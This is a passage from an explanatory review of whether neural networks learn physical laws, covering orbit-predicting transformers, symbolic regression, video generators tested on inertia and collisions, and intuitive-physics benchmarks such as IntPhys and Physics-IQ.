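The program can arrive at mass by comparing different balls hanging at rest from the same spring. The spring's length depends only on which ball hangs from it, so the program can treat the stretch as a property of the ball and use that number in other experiments. This number resembles the hidden numbers in BACON's later versions. The program then uses symbolic regression to look for relations among its growing set of concepts. When a relation holds in one experiment but fails in another, the program tries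 adding a term. For example, it can add one term for springs and another for gravity to a rule for the energy of freely moving balls. The program recovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation.

Fang and colleagues describe this as discovery without prior physical knowledge. Nobody gave the program a formula for force, but the list of experiments contains a great deal of physics. The researchers chose to study springs and balls, labelled them as separate objects, and arranged for the same ball to appear in several experiments. Each experiment isolates a few effects, much as Cavendish's enclosure kept out draughts. The simulator also runs on Newtonian mechanics, so there were certain to be short, exact laws to find. Of these programs, AI-Newton still comes closest to the step from Kepler to Newton, because it shows that a machine can define mass for itself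 once it has the right experiments.

### Without clean data, units or variables

Noise harms the search for a law more than it harms prediction. Zheng and colleagues added random errors to the measurements given to GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. Even the lowest noise level, 0.0001, reduced its accuracy in finding the right formula by 13 to 15 percent. As they raised the level a thousandfold, this accuracy kept falling but its prediction errors changed little, so the model increasingly submitted wrong formulas that predicted almost as well as before.

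Methods that rely on rates of change also magnify measurement errors, because they use differences between nearby readings. Filming the falling apple at twice the frame rate, for instance, would make the error in each three-frame estimate of its acceleration four times larger. Programs can still extract equations from real data, as Schmidt and Lipson showed with pendulums, but their equipment tracked known points on a known apparatus.

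If the units are missing as well, AI Feynman cannot carry out its first step, dimensional analysis, and has to search for a formula in nine variables instead of six. It also loses the clue to the inverse-square law that the units of *G* provide. The learner with the webcam was missing the same information.

Missing variables are an even harder problem. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that NewtonBench tells the learner the relevant variables for every task, and *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) makes the same criticism of interactive physics tests in general. *DiscoverPhysics* therefore puts language models in simulated worlds with features such as invisible particles, extra dimensions or forces that change over time. According to *EvoSCM* (2026), an attempt succeeds only if the model both predicts the motion and explains it well enough. Yu and colleagues' record-keeping procedure reduced prediction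 errors in these worlds by up to 94.1 percent compared with the best alternative, but even a large relative improvement can leave a model far from the correct law.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tests whether models can work out a physical law from descriptions that contain no numbers. The models read 12 plain descriptions of a world in which force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, so a block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it. This rule is close to the Aristotelian physics that Kepler grew up with, so to find it a model has to reverse the shift from velocity to acceleration that all its textbooks take for granted.

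Lipson, by then at Columbia University, also returned to the question of where variables come from. Columbia Engineering describes a program that searches raw video for the smallest set of variables that fully describes the motion. The right number for a double pendulum is four (an angle and an angular velocity for each arm), and the program estimated 4.7. The researchers examined four of the variables it found. Two loosely matched the angles of the arms, but the researchers could not identify the other two, so even an accurate equation in those variables would have been hard to connect with any other law of mechanics.

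## A transformer trained on planetary orbits

The neural network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of planetary positions had his second and third laws of motion built in. Vafa and colleagues built neither law into their transformer and trained it only to predict where planets go next. It predicted orbits very well but did not use Newton's mechanics on new tasks. In 2026, Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the form of its training data. After they made three changes, a transformer represented forces internally. Researchers now dispute how much physics those changes already contained.

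### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets. The suns had between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of ours. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 positions at intervals of either a week or six months, with a marker at the start to show which interval was used. The positions lay on a flat map 100 astronomical units (AU) across, where 1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The researchers divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, an item in a fixed vocabulary, like a word in a language model. The network had 109 million adjustable weights, which is small by current standards.

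The transformer's predictions for unseen solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. One step ahead, the transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet would stay where it was. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues left out the small forces between the simulated planets to save computation. Every orbit was an exact ellipse, and the simulator used Kepler's equation to place planets on it. Much of the advantage of Newton's law over Kepler's laws is that it explains small departures from ellipses, and this training set had none. A network that had learned only Kepler's laws, plus how the period depends on the sun's mass, could have scored perfectly.

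### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues investigated what the network had learned besides prediction by studying how it generalised from a few examples of a new task. Their method, called an inductive bias probe, compares the network with a postulated world model, here the Newtonian state of masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

1. They made 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. Every example paired an orbit with a number calculated from its Newtonian state by a simple weighted sum. The weights differed between data sets and had no physical meaning.
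2. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the trained network on each data set, which gave 100 networks.
3. All 100 networks made predictions for the same set of other orbits.
4. For each pair of these orbits, the researchers measured how far apart the two predictions were, averaged over the 100 networks.
5. They repeated this with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state instead of a list of positions.
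6. They grouped the pairs by the oracle's average gap and plotted the network's average gap for each group.

The plot works like a calibration curve for weather forecasts, where it should rain on 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. If the oracle's predictions for two orbits typically differ by 0.3, the network's should too, so all the points should fall on a 45-degree line. If the network's predictions instead differed by 1.0 whether the oracle's differed by 0.1 or by 2.0, the plot would be flat, and the network's predictions would not reflect the state. The probe checks only whether the network makes similar predictions for orbits in similar states. It does not score accuracy, since many rules can fit 100 examples.

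The transformer's points were far from the line. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

This comparison was unfair in one respect, because the oracle received the planets' masses and the transformer could hardly have inferred them. A planet like the Earth moves a sun like ours by only about 3 millionths of an AU, roughly a five-thousandth of a bin. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies then move visibly, and both masses can be calculated from their paths. The ratio of their distances from the common centre gives the ratio of the masses, and the period and separation give the total. They also made the test easier by showing the network two correct answers from each test orbit. The points were still far from the line, so the missing masses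 were not the main problem.

The same probe on the board game Othello suggests that such networks learn what can come next instead of the full state of the system. A transformer trained on lists of moves almost always proposed a legal next move. But after fine-tuning, it was more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same moves. Training on the next token does little to reward a network for distinguishing situations that continue in the same way. According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the networks built a realistic model in the simplest examples, but this ability faded quickly as the examples became more complex.

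A network can do poorly on the probe and still have learned something useful about the state. Training on Othello games lowered the transformer's score for telling boards apart, from 0.84 out of 1 to 0.62, but raised its accuracy at judging which colour had more pieces from 75 to 96 percent.

### Formulas for the force

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network's force predictions directly. They fine-tuned the orbit network on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the points. They rescaled the forces so that the strongest in each orbit had length 1, which removed the masses from the problem, but the network still predicted the remaining forces poorly. An oracle that copied from the two most similar known states predicted them well from the same labels.

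For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression to look for a short formula that reproduced its predictions from the two masses, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the distance *r*. Newton's law is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where ∝ means "is proportional to". The search ran on five samples and returned five other formulas:

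| Sample | Formula for the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | *F* ∝ (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | *F* ∝ cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of these formulas do not contain the distance, and they barely vary, since the cosine of a sine or cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1. A search tends to return formulas like these when nothing short fits. With the oracle's predictions, the same search found Newton's law all five times, so the method can recover a law when the predictions follow one. In the experiment with two similar masses, the transformer's predictions gave *F* ∝ *m*₁/exp(*r*), which does weaken with distance.

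Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it built a different law for each sample, but their evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that no simple law describes the network's predictions. The five samples were random draws from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The formulas probably differ because the search for them fit accidental features of each sample.

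### Language models on the same problem

Unlike the orbit network, large language models were trained on text that states Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet in each of five solar systems. Each path had 450 positions, and the true strength of the force was given for ten of them. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun, but called the forces only "outcomes", and asked them to fill in the other 440.

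Most of the answers were poor. Symbolic regression gave *F* ∝ *m*₁ for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *F* ∝ 1/(*m*₂ − 0.50) for Claude Sonnet 4. Neither formula includes distance. The task was solvable, at least in the example that Vafa and colleagues published. In that example, the planet moves from about 27.0 to 25.6 units from its sun, which increases an inverse-square force by 11 percent. A model could have checked such a law against the ten known values.

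With only five solar systems, though, the formulas mostly reflect differences between systems. The instructions given to the model may matter even more. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 65 percent of the tasks when other researchers explicitly asked it to find altered physical laws and let it choose experiments. In the orbit test, it apparently failed to recognise that a law it had read about applied to an unlabelled column of numbers.

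The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* presented the work as proof that AI models are not ready to make scientific discoveries. One small network and a test on five solar systems can't support a conclusion that broad.

### What the tokens did to space

Liu and colleagues started with the bins. A network begins training with a random list of numbers for each token, so bin 3,500 starts out no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 10. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

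Liu and colleagues tested how well the orbit network had learned where each bin lies by applying a linear probe to the version that Vafa's group had released. A linear probe looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that matches a known quantity, in this case the coordinate of each bin. The best match had an R² of about 0.86 on both axes. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, that means a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A circular orbit plotted from the probe's estimates appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

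The network must have had better information about positions in some other form, or it could not have predicted orbits so precisely. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be stored non-linearly. They argue that a good linear map is achievable anyway, and they used a simpler problem, a point swinging back and forth on a line, to study what it takes. With *D* training tokens and *V* bins, the shortfall followed

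1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Adding data improved the map less when the data set was already very large, and using more than about eight numbers to represent each token hardly helped.

The bins also caused a more basic problem, because they were too wide to record the force's weekly effect accurately. The Sun's pull changes the Earth's weekly movement by about 0.0145 AU from one week to the next, which is roughly the width of one bin (0.0143 AU). For Neptune, the change is about a nine-hundredth of a bin. A few neighbouring positions therefore contain almost no usable information about the force, and a network trained on such data does better to fit a curve through a long history.

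Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates, which the network reads and predicts as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this too and found that tokens worked better. This seems to be because, with continuous coordinates, small errors build up when the network predicts from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Tokens limit this drift by rounding each prediction to a bin.

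Liu and colleagues remedied this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the target exact, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. Noise of 0.1 units gave the best results, for orbits with average radii of 0.5 to 2 units. After they tuned both versions, continuous coordinates beat tokens at every training set size they tried.

### Why two past positions can be enough

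The third change was to shorten the history the network sees. In Newton's mechanics, a force changes a body's velocity. If nothing pulls on a planet, it moves as far in the next interval as in the last, so the next position is 2·current − previous. Gravity adds a change of velocity towards the sun, equal to the acceleration times the interval Δ*t*, and over one interval this moves the planet by the acceleration times Δ*t*². The result is

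next = 2·current − previous − *GM*·*r*/|*r*|³·Δ*t*²

where *r* is the current position measured from the sun, |*r*| is its distance, *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the sun's mass.

For a circular orbit of radius 1 with *GM* = 1 and Δ*t* = 0.2, the previous position is (0.9801, −0.1987) and the current one is (1, 0).

- Without gravity, the next position would be 2·(1, 0) − (0.9801, −0.1987) = (1.0199, 0.1987).
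- Gravity subtracts 1 × (1, 0) × 0.04 = (0.04, 0), which gives (0.9799, 0.1987).
- The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

The rule misses by about 0.0001 units, compared with 0.04 if one leaves gravity out. Earlier positions would add nothing.

That is true only because *GM* is known. Liu and colleagues gave every simulated sun the same *GM* of 1 and used a single time interval, so a network could learn both values from the training set as a whole. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the sun's mass varied tenfold, so a network would need at least three positions of a planet to infer it.

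The rule also works only over short intervals. In the smallest and most elongated orbit that Liu and colleagues allowed, the planet passes 0.1 units from the sun, where the acceleration is 100. The rule would move the planet 4 units in one step, although the whole orbit is 1 unit long. A network trained on such orbits has to learn something more exact than this rule.

Even the version without gravity may be awkward for a transformer. Liu's *Physics 1 -- Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion* examines attention, the operation by which a transformer combines earlier items. A single attention operation takes an average with positive weights, but predicting uniform linear motion requires a weight of −1 on the previous position. Other parts of the network can do the subtraction.

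### Long histories give ellipses, short ones give forces

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on continuous coordinates, varying the context length, which is the number of past positions available for each prediction. They then used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. The first was the strength and components of the force. The second was the lengths of the ellipse's long and short axes, and a vector that points along the long axis and grows as the ellipse gets more elongated.

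| Context length | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

As the context grew longer between these extremes, the ellipse became steadily easier to read out and the force became harder. Liu and colleagues call the network with the long context Keplerian and the one with the short context Newtonian. On this view, the original transformer's main problem was that it lacked the spatial map any world model needs, and repairing the map alone would have led it to a Keplerian model. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu compares this to people who can predict the flight of a ball without knowing any equations.

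The labels exaggerate the difference between the two networks, since each contains a good deal of both descriptions. A probe shows only that a quantity can be read out of a network. Vafa and colleagues had already objected that when several descriptions can be read out, a probe cannot show which one the network uses. Their own test measures how a network adapts to new tasks, so a high R² for force does not show that the short-context network would pass it.

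On nearly circular orbits, a high R² for force would be unsurprising. The formula above can be rearranged to give the force from the previous, current and next positions, so a probe could find the force in any network that represented all three accurately. On elongated orbits, the formula is inaccurate near the sun, so the R² of 0.999 is still evidence that the short-context network computes something close to the force.

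### How much the experimenters supplied

Liu and colleagues conclude that simple, general biases are enough to lead a network to the correct world model, and that these biases "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". There is a good case for this, because smooth space, tolerance of small errors and the greater importance of the recent past are reasonable assumptions in nearly all of physics, and none of them involves masses, energy or an inverse square. A context of two positions would suit any force that depends on position, and the network had to learn from the data how gravity varies with distance. The researchers who built in Newton's second and third laws supplied far more prior knowledge.

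But Liu and colleagues explain that they took the context length of two from Newton's mechanics, a second-order theory in which the next state depends only on the current and previous positions. If forces set a body's velocity directly, as in Aristotelian physics, one position would have been enough. So the choice of two already includes the idea that forces change velocity, which was one of the hardest conceptual steps in the history of mechanics.

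The hint contains less than seven bits of information, enough to pick one context length out of 100, and a machine could try them all. But it would then need a reason to choose a length of two, because the networks with longer contexts made smaller prediction errors. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise than a step-by-step calculation of forces. A search guided by prediction scores would therefore have chosen Kepler's ellipses over a calculation of forces.

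A preference for simplicity might solve this problem if the model looked for the shortest history that predicts nearly as well as a long one. A single position would not be enough, because it does not show which way the planet is moving, but two would work well on clean data. This rule requires no knowledge of Newton, though someone would have to decide what counts as "nearly as well". With coarse data such as the weekly bins, the rule would probably not lead to a history of two positions.

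The machine would also need someone to recognise the force. A probe finds only quantities that the researcher already knows how to calculate, and the network never produces an equation. Liu and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work and suggest adding a program that searches the network for simple relations. Their network also could not have found how gravity depends on mass, because the mass never changed. Their conclusion is broader than their experiment, which supports only the claim that a general-purpose network can learn how acceleration depends on position when given exact positions, one fixed sun and a history of the right length.

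The Keplerian solution never fails within these simulations, so no test drawn from them could show that it is a shortcut. It would fail with two heavy planets that disturb each other's orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope better with such out-of-distribution cases.

### Later experiments

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and the next-token training but added physics in other ways. In one version, the network was also trained to estimate each planet's angular momentum, which the researchers calculated from the simulation. This improved its predicted orbits, even though it did not use the estimate when generating them. Constant angular momentum is equivalent to Kepler's law of equal areas, so the added training signal was real physics, but it could not by itself identify an inverse-square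 force.

Another version kept the full history and added a small module that uses only the two latest positions of each body. The module computes a proposed next movement from the distances between the bodies and their relative motion. This also improved the forecasts. Liu recommends a similar design in his essay on Kepler's laws. He considers a hard limit on context undesirable because other tasks need a long memory, and suggests that only part of a network should work locally.

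Christou and colleagues also found that a better estimate of a physical quantity, or of the acceleration at one moment, does not necessarily make long forecasts more reliable. They cite earlier work by Gruver and colleagues on networks designed around energy. The apparent advantage of these networks could come from the choice of coordinates and from modelling acceleration directly. If so, much of their performance may also depend on the assumption that forces change velocity.

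*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that researchers can only choose which inductive bias to use and how explicitly to build it in. Liu's essay also proposes changing the training data as an alternative. Ellipses can't describe chaotic motion, but Newton's laws describe both chaotic and planetary motion, so a network trained on both might have to learn the more general rule. There is some evidence against relying on this approach. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five network designs on eight kinds of physical dynamics. More complex training data, pretraining and larger models helped in some conditions, but none reliably removed the networks' biases or made the networks robust out of distribution.

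## Video generators and the laws of motion

The orbit networks received each planet's position directly. A video generator receives only coloured pixels, so it has to pick out the objects before it can learn how they move. But video of things falling, rolling and colliding is abundant, and OpenAI has suggested that generators such as its Sora could become simulators of the physical world. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested that idea in controlled experiments in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*.

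### Balls in a simulated world

Kang and colleagues trained their generators from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training videos contained. A simulator drew coloured balls in a flat world 10 units wide. Some videos showed a ball moving sideways at constant speed, some showed two balls colliding without losing energy, and others showed a ball flying off sideways and falling. Each video had 32 frames, a tenth of a second apart. The generators received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the velocities, and had to produce the rest. They were diffusion models, networks that start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video is left.

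In the training videos, the balls had radii of 0.7 to 1.5 units and speeds of 1 to 4 units per second. The researchers measured the speeds in the generated videos and compared them with the simulator's. For a single ball at constant speed, a small network trained on 30,000 videos was off by 0.022 units per second on new balls from the same range. A network 14 times larger, trained on 3 million videos, was off by 0.012. The measuring method had an error of 0.010, so the larger network's result was nearly perfect.

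The out-of-distribution tests used balls that were smaller or larger than those in training, slower than 0.8 or faster than 4.5. On these tests, the larger network's error was 0.427, about 35 times its in-distribution error. More data did not reliably help. A mid-sized network's error was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. The largest set amounts to 111 days of footage of a ball moving at constant speed, as the law of inertia requires.

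A generator that replaced every unfamiliar speed with the nearest one from its training range would be off by an average of 0.6 on the slow balls and 1.25 on the fast ones. The measured error is smaller than both, but it includes tests in which only the ball's size was unfamiliar, so it is hard to tell how much of the law of inertia the network had learned.

Gaps inside the training range caused less trouble. A generator trained only on speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4 tended to shift the speeds in between towards one of those ranges. Most of the errors disappeared when the researchers narrowed the gap, or filled in part of it without adding more videos. In collisions, the generator did well on new pairs of speeds that lay between those in its training data, but badly on pairs beyond them.

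### New combinations of familiar objects

The third kind of test lies between these two. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which balls, bars and jars fall and hit one another. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which allows 70 combinations. They held back ten combinations from training and asked ten people whether generated videos of them looked physically right.

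| Combinations in training | Training videos | Judged abnormal on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 10% |

A smaller network trained on all 60 combinations produced 24 percent abnormal videos, so network size also helped. Kang and colleagues credit the variety of combinations more than the amount of data. This table can't separate the two effects, because variety and amount increased together, but the experiments with gaps in the speeds support their explanation.

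This measure is also weaker than the one for single balls, because the evaluators judged by first impression and would pass a jar that landed slightly too late. The results show that scale makes motion look more plausible, but not whether the speeds were right.

### What copying the nearest example looks like

Kang and colleagues suspected that the generators were imitating the most similar training video. To find out what counted as similar, they made pairs of attributes conflict. In one experiment, they trained a generator on videos in which all the red balls were slow and all the blue ones were fast, then tested it on a slow blue ball.

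Suppose that slow means 1 unit per second, fast means 4, and every ball has a radius of 1 unit. In the three given frames, the test ball is at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 units. By the law of inertia, it should be at 1.2 units ten frames later. No training video shows a slow blue ball, so a generator that copies has two candidates:

- **A slow red ball** has the right positions and the wrong colour. At the resolution that Kang and colleagues used, the ball covers about 515 pixels. All of them differ in all three frames, which makes about 1,540 differing pixels.
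- **A fast blue ball** has the right colour but is at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 units. It still overlaps the test ball, so only the crescents at the edges differ. That makes none in the first frame, about 200 in the second and 390 in the third, or roughly 590 in total.

By this count the fast blue ball is much nearer. A generator that copied it outright would move the ball 0.4 units per frame, so ten frames later the ball would be at 4.2 units instead of 1.2. The real generator made the same kind of error. It sped up slow blue balls well beyond their speed in the given frames, but never changed their colour. When every ball in training was red, the speeds stayed accurate, so the conflict with colour must have caused the error.

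Similar experiments with other pairs gave an order of priority, with colour first, then size, speed and shape. For example, a generator trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square, and colour took priority over shape in all 1,400 tests of this kind. Kang and colleagues think the order reflects how many pixels each attribute changes, much as the image classifiers relied more on cues that filled more of the picture. Tests with rings and balls support this explanation. Turning a ring into a ball changes many pixels because the hole has to be filled in, and in these tests colour did not always take priority over shape.

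Copying the nearest example is a shortcut here and does not help the generator learn the law of inertia faster. In another case, the researchers trained a generator on fast balls moving in both directions and then gave it slow balls moving to the right. Some of these reversed direction immediately after the given frames, apparently because the generator copied a fast ball moving left as a close enough match.

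Copying may not be the whole explanation. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested still-image diffusion models against a baseline that always gives the nearest training example. The models beat the baseline at all but one of the object sizes outside the training range, but they did not generalize far beyond that range. When asked to place an object at a given position, their accuracy was 49 percent at 4.6 pixels outside the range and 11 percent at 5.8 pixels.

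### Detecting impossible events

A network might learn some physics from video without being able to generate video that follows it. Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with infants, who can't say what they expect. In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant watches two nearly identical scenes, one of which is impossible, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to reappear.

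Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this test to V-JEPA, a network developed at Meta. V-JEPA does not predict pixels. One part of it, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers, and another part predicts the numbers for a hidden portion of the video. The two parts train together, so the encoder can drop details that nobody could predict, such as the flicker of leaves. In place of looking time, Garrido and colleagues used the prediction error:

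surprise = distance between the predicted and the actual numbers for the next frames

V-JEPA gets a pair of videos right if its surprise is higher for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50 percent. It scored 98 percent on the IntPhys test, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel. A network that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video did only slightly better than untrained networks. A V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance on IntPhys. Because V-JEPA has no built-in notion of an object, Garrido and colleagues argue that a learner does not need innate knowledge of objects to acquire expectations about how they behave.

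The results varied a lot by property. On GRASP, a smaller version of V-JEPA scored 98 percent on whether objects need support and 75 percent on gravity, compared with 58 and 55 percent for untrained networks. It showed no significant gain over the untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the video length that gave each model its best result on each property.

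This is good evidence that a network can learn some regularities of the physical world from passive data, but the regularities are far from Newton's laws. Objects persist, keep their shape and move along continuous paths in Aristotelian physics too. The test also checks only which of two videos has the larger error, so a network could pass it without accurately predicting how fast things fall.

### The harder IntPhys 2 test

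Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) later published *IntPhys 2*, a harder version with realistic scenery, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of view. Its videos come in groups of four. In one group, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and the ball either rolls straight on or changes course. Each motion is possible on one path and impossible on the other. This design blocks one family of shortcuts, because a network can't succeed by labelling one kind of motion impossible regardless of the path.

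| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA fell from near-perfect scores to little better than chance. Its success on the original test may have depended on the simple scenes, which would make it a shortcut. Alternatively, the network may have failed to retain information about the hidden object, since some of these networks process only 16 frames at a time. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations. They also come from 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

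### Comparing generated video with real video

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests commercial generators on real events. The researchers filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, from three angles. A generator receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that opening, usually with a written description of the scene, and has to produce the next five seconds.

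The Physics-IQ score combines four comparisons with the real film: where things move, where and when they move, how much they move in each place, and how much the pixels differ. The first three divide the area in which both videos show movement by the area in which either does. If 1,000 pixels move in each video and 500 of these coincide, the overlap is 500/1,500, or 0.33. Two real takes of the same experiment never match exactly, so the researchers filmed everything twice and set the agreement between takes at 100 percent. If the two takes overlap by 0.67, an overlap of 0.33 scores about 50 percent.

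The best generator of early 2025 scored 29.5 percent, and how realistic a generator's videos looked was unrelated to its score. But a low score does not always mean bad physics, because a single frame does not show how fast a ball is rolling. A video that gives the ball the wrong speed can lose points even if it obeys the laws of motion. Kang and colleagues supplied three frames for this reason.

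In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) also found that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They rewrote the descriptions, removed the stray movement and scored each video separately, as the average of four ratios capped at 1. When they tested six newer generators on both versions of the test, the rankings agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.46, where 1 would mean the same order). Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. Sora 2 gained the most, largely because the new descriptions stopped unwanted camera movement, which is unrelated to the laws of motion.

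*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out another difficulty, which is that a generated apple may fall simply because the text prompt described it falling. Rädsch and colleagues tried to prevent this by writing prompts that describe the set-up and whatever starts the event, but not the outcome.

Other tests use automated questions about each video instead of real film. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), Sora 2 scored 0.95 out of 1 for showing the right objects and 0.69 for physics, while Google's Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68. The gap between the object and physics scores is large enough to be meaningful, but the 0.01 difference between the two generators' physics scores is too small to be.

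### Measuring quantities in generated video

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that measures the objects in a video and checks a physical relation between them. The researchers wanted to avoid relying on an automated judge's accuracy on physics, noting that GPT-5.5, used as such a judge, answered only 64.6 percent of physics questions correctly. They ran each of the test's 40 tasks four times on eight generators, though not on Sora or Veo.

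They chose relations that do not depend on the unknown scale of the video. A ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed *v* rises to a height of *v*²/4*g* and lands at a distance of *v*²/*g*. The height should therefore be a quarter of the distance, whatever the speed, the strength of gravity or the size of a pixel. Most measurements earn

score = 1 / (1 + |*e*|/*a*)

where *e* is the error and *a* is a tolerance. With the tolerance of 0.2 that they use for pendulum lengths, an error of 20 percent earns half marks.

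The physics score makes up 85 percent of the total. The other 15 percent is for consistency, such as objects not vanishing. If a video's consistency is below 80 out of 100, its physics score counts as zero. Computer animations that obeyed the laws averaged 97.5 for physics, so the measurements work at least on clean pictures. The two best generators did much worse overall:

| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 |
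|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 |
| Projectile motion | 29.1 | 39.0 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| Water level as floating ice melts | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| The same with a stone in the ice | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 |

Free fall shows most clearly that motion can look plausible while its quantities are wrong. Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, yet the eight generators averaged only 26.6 out of 100. Between 12 and 15 of those points came from consistency, so the physics score alone, rescaled to 100, was about 14 to 17. As with the falling stone, the distance should grow with the square of the time, and none of the generators reliably came close to this relation.

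The ice tasks suggest that a correct result can mislead. When plain floating ice melts, the water level stays the same. If a stone is frozen into the ice, the level drops, because the stone displaces its own weight in water while afloat but only its own volume, which is less, once it sinks. Seedance did very well on the first task, and no generator earned any physics points on the second. Seedance could have produced this pattern with a shortcut, always leaving the water level unchanged, but the scores alone don't prove that it did.

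*PhysicsMind* (2026) similarly reports that models that can identify the heavier side of a lever may still fail to generate a video of the lever coming to rest in the right position.

### From correct quantities to a law

Even a perfect score on free fall would not show that a generator had learned a law that applies in new conditions. The internet is full of videos of objects falling under the Earth's gravity, and a generator could reproduce their timing without being able to correctly continue a video filmed on the Moon. Outsiders usually can't check what a commercial generator was trained on, so they can't be sure a test is out of distribution. Kang and colleagues therefore trained their own generators.

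They also tested one generator already trained on ordinary video, fine-tuning Stable Video Diffusion on the balls moving at constant speed. Its error was 0.05 within the training range and 0.91 outside it, both worse than for a network trained only on the balls. The earlier training evidently didn't supply a usable law of inertia. But internet footage looks very different from flat coloured discs, and Stable Video Diffusion is old by now, so this is weak evidence about current generators. Giving networks trained from scratch the initial state in numbers or words didn't help either, and in collisions both additions made the out-of-distribution errors worse.

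*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that generators capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. It leaves open whether passively recorded video can ever be enough to learn those laws. Motamed and colleagues explain that optimists think a model can't keep predicting the next frame without learning how things move, while sceptics answer that a model that never intervenes can't tell causes from correlations.

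The sceptics' argument does not explain the failure on a single ball. Three frames contain all the information needed to continue its motion, and a learner with a bias towards constant velocity would have succeeded from passive data. Being able to intervene might still have helped, because the learner could have tested a slow blue ball and found that colour has no effect on speed.

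## Weather and protein models that predict without being given the equations

The video generators learned from passive data and failed on a single ball that moved faster or slower than those in training. Networks trained on past weather also learn from passive data, since nobody can rerun a storm, yet their forecasts now rival those computed from the equations of physics. Networks that predict protein structures have had similar success. Researchers in both fields have since tested whether the networks learned any of the physics behind their predictions.

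### GraphCast and the current standing of learned forecasts

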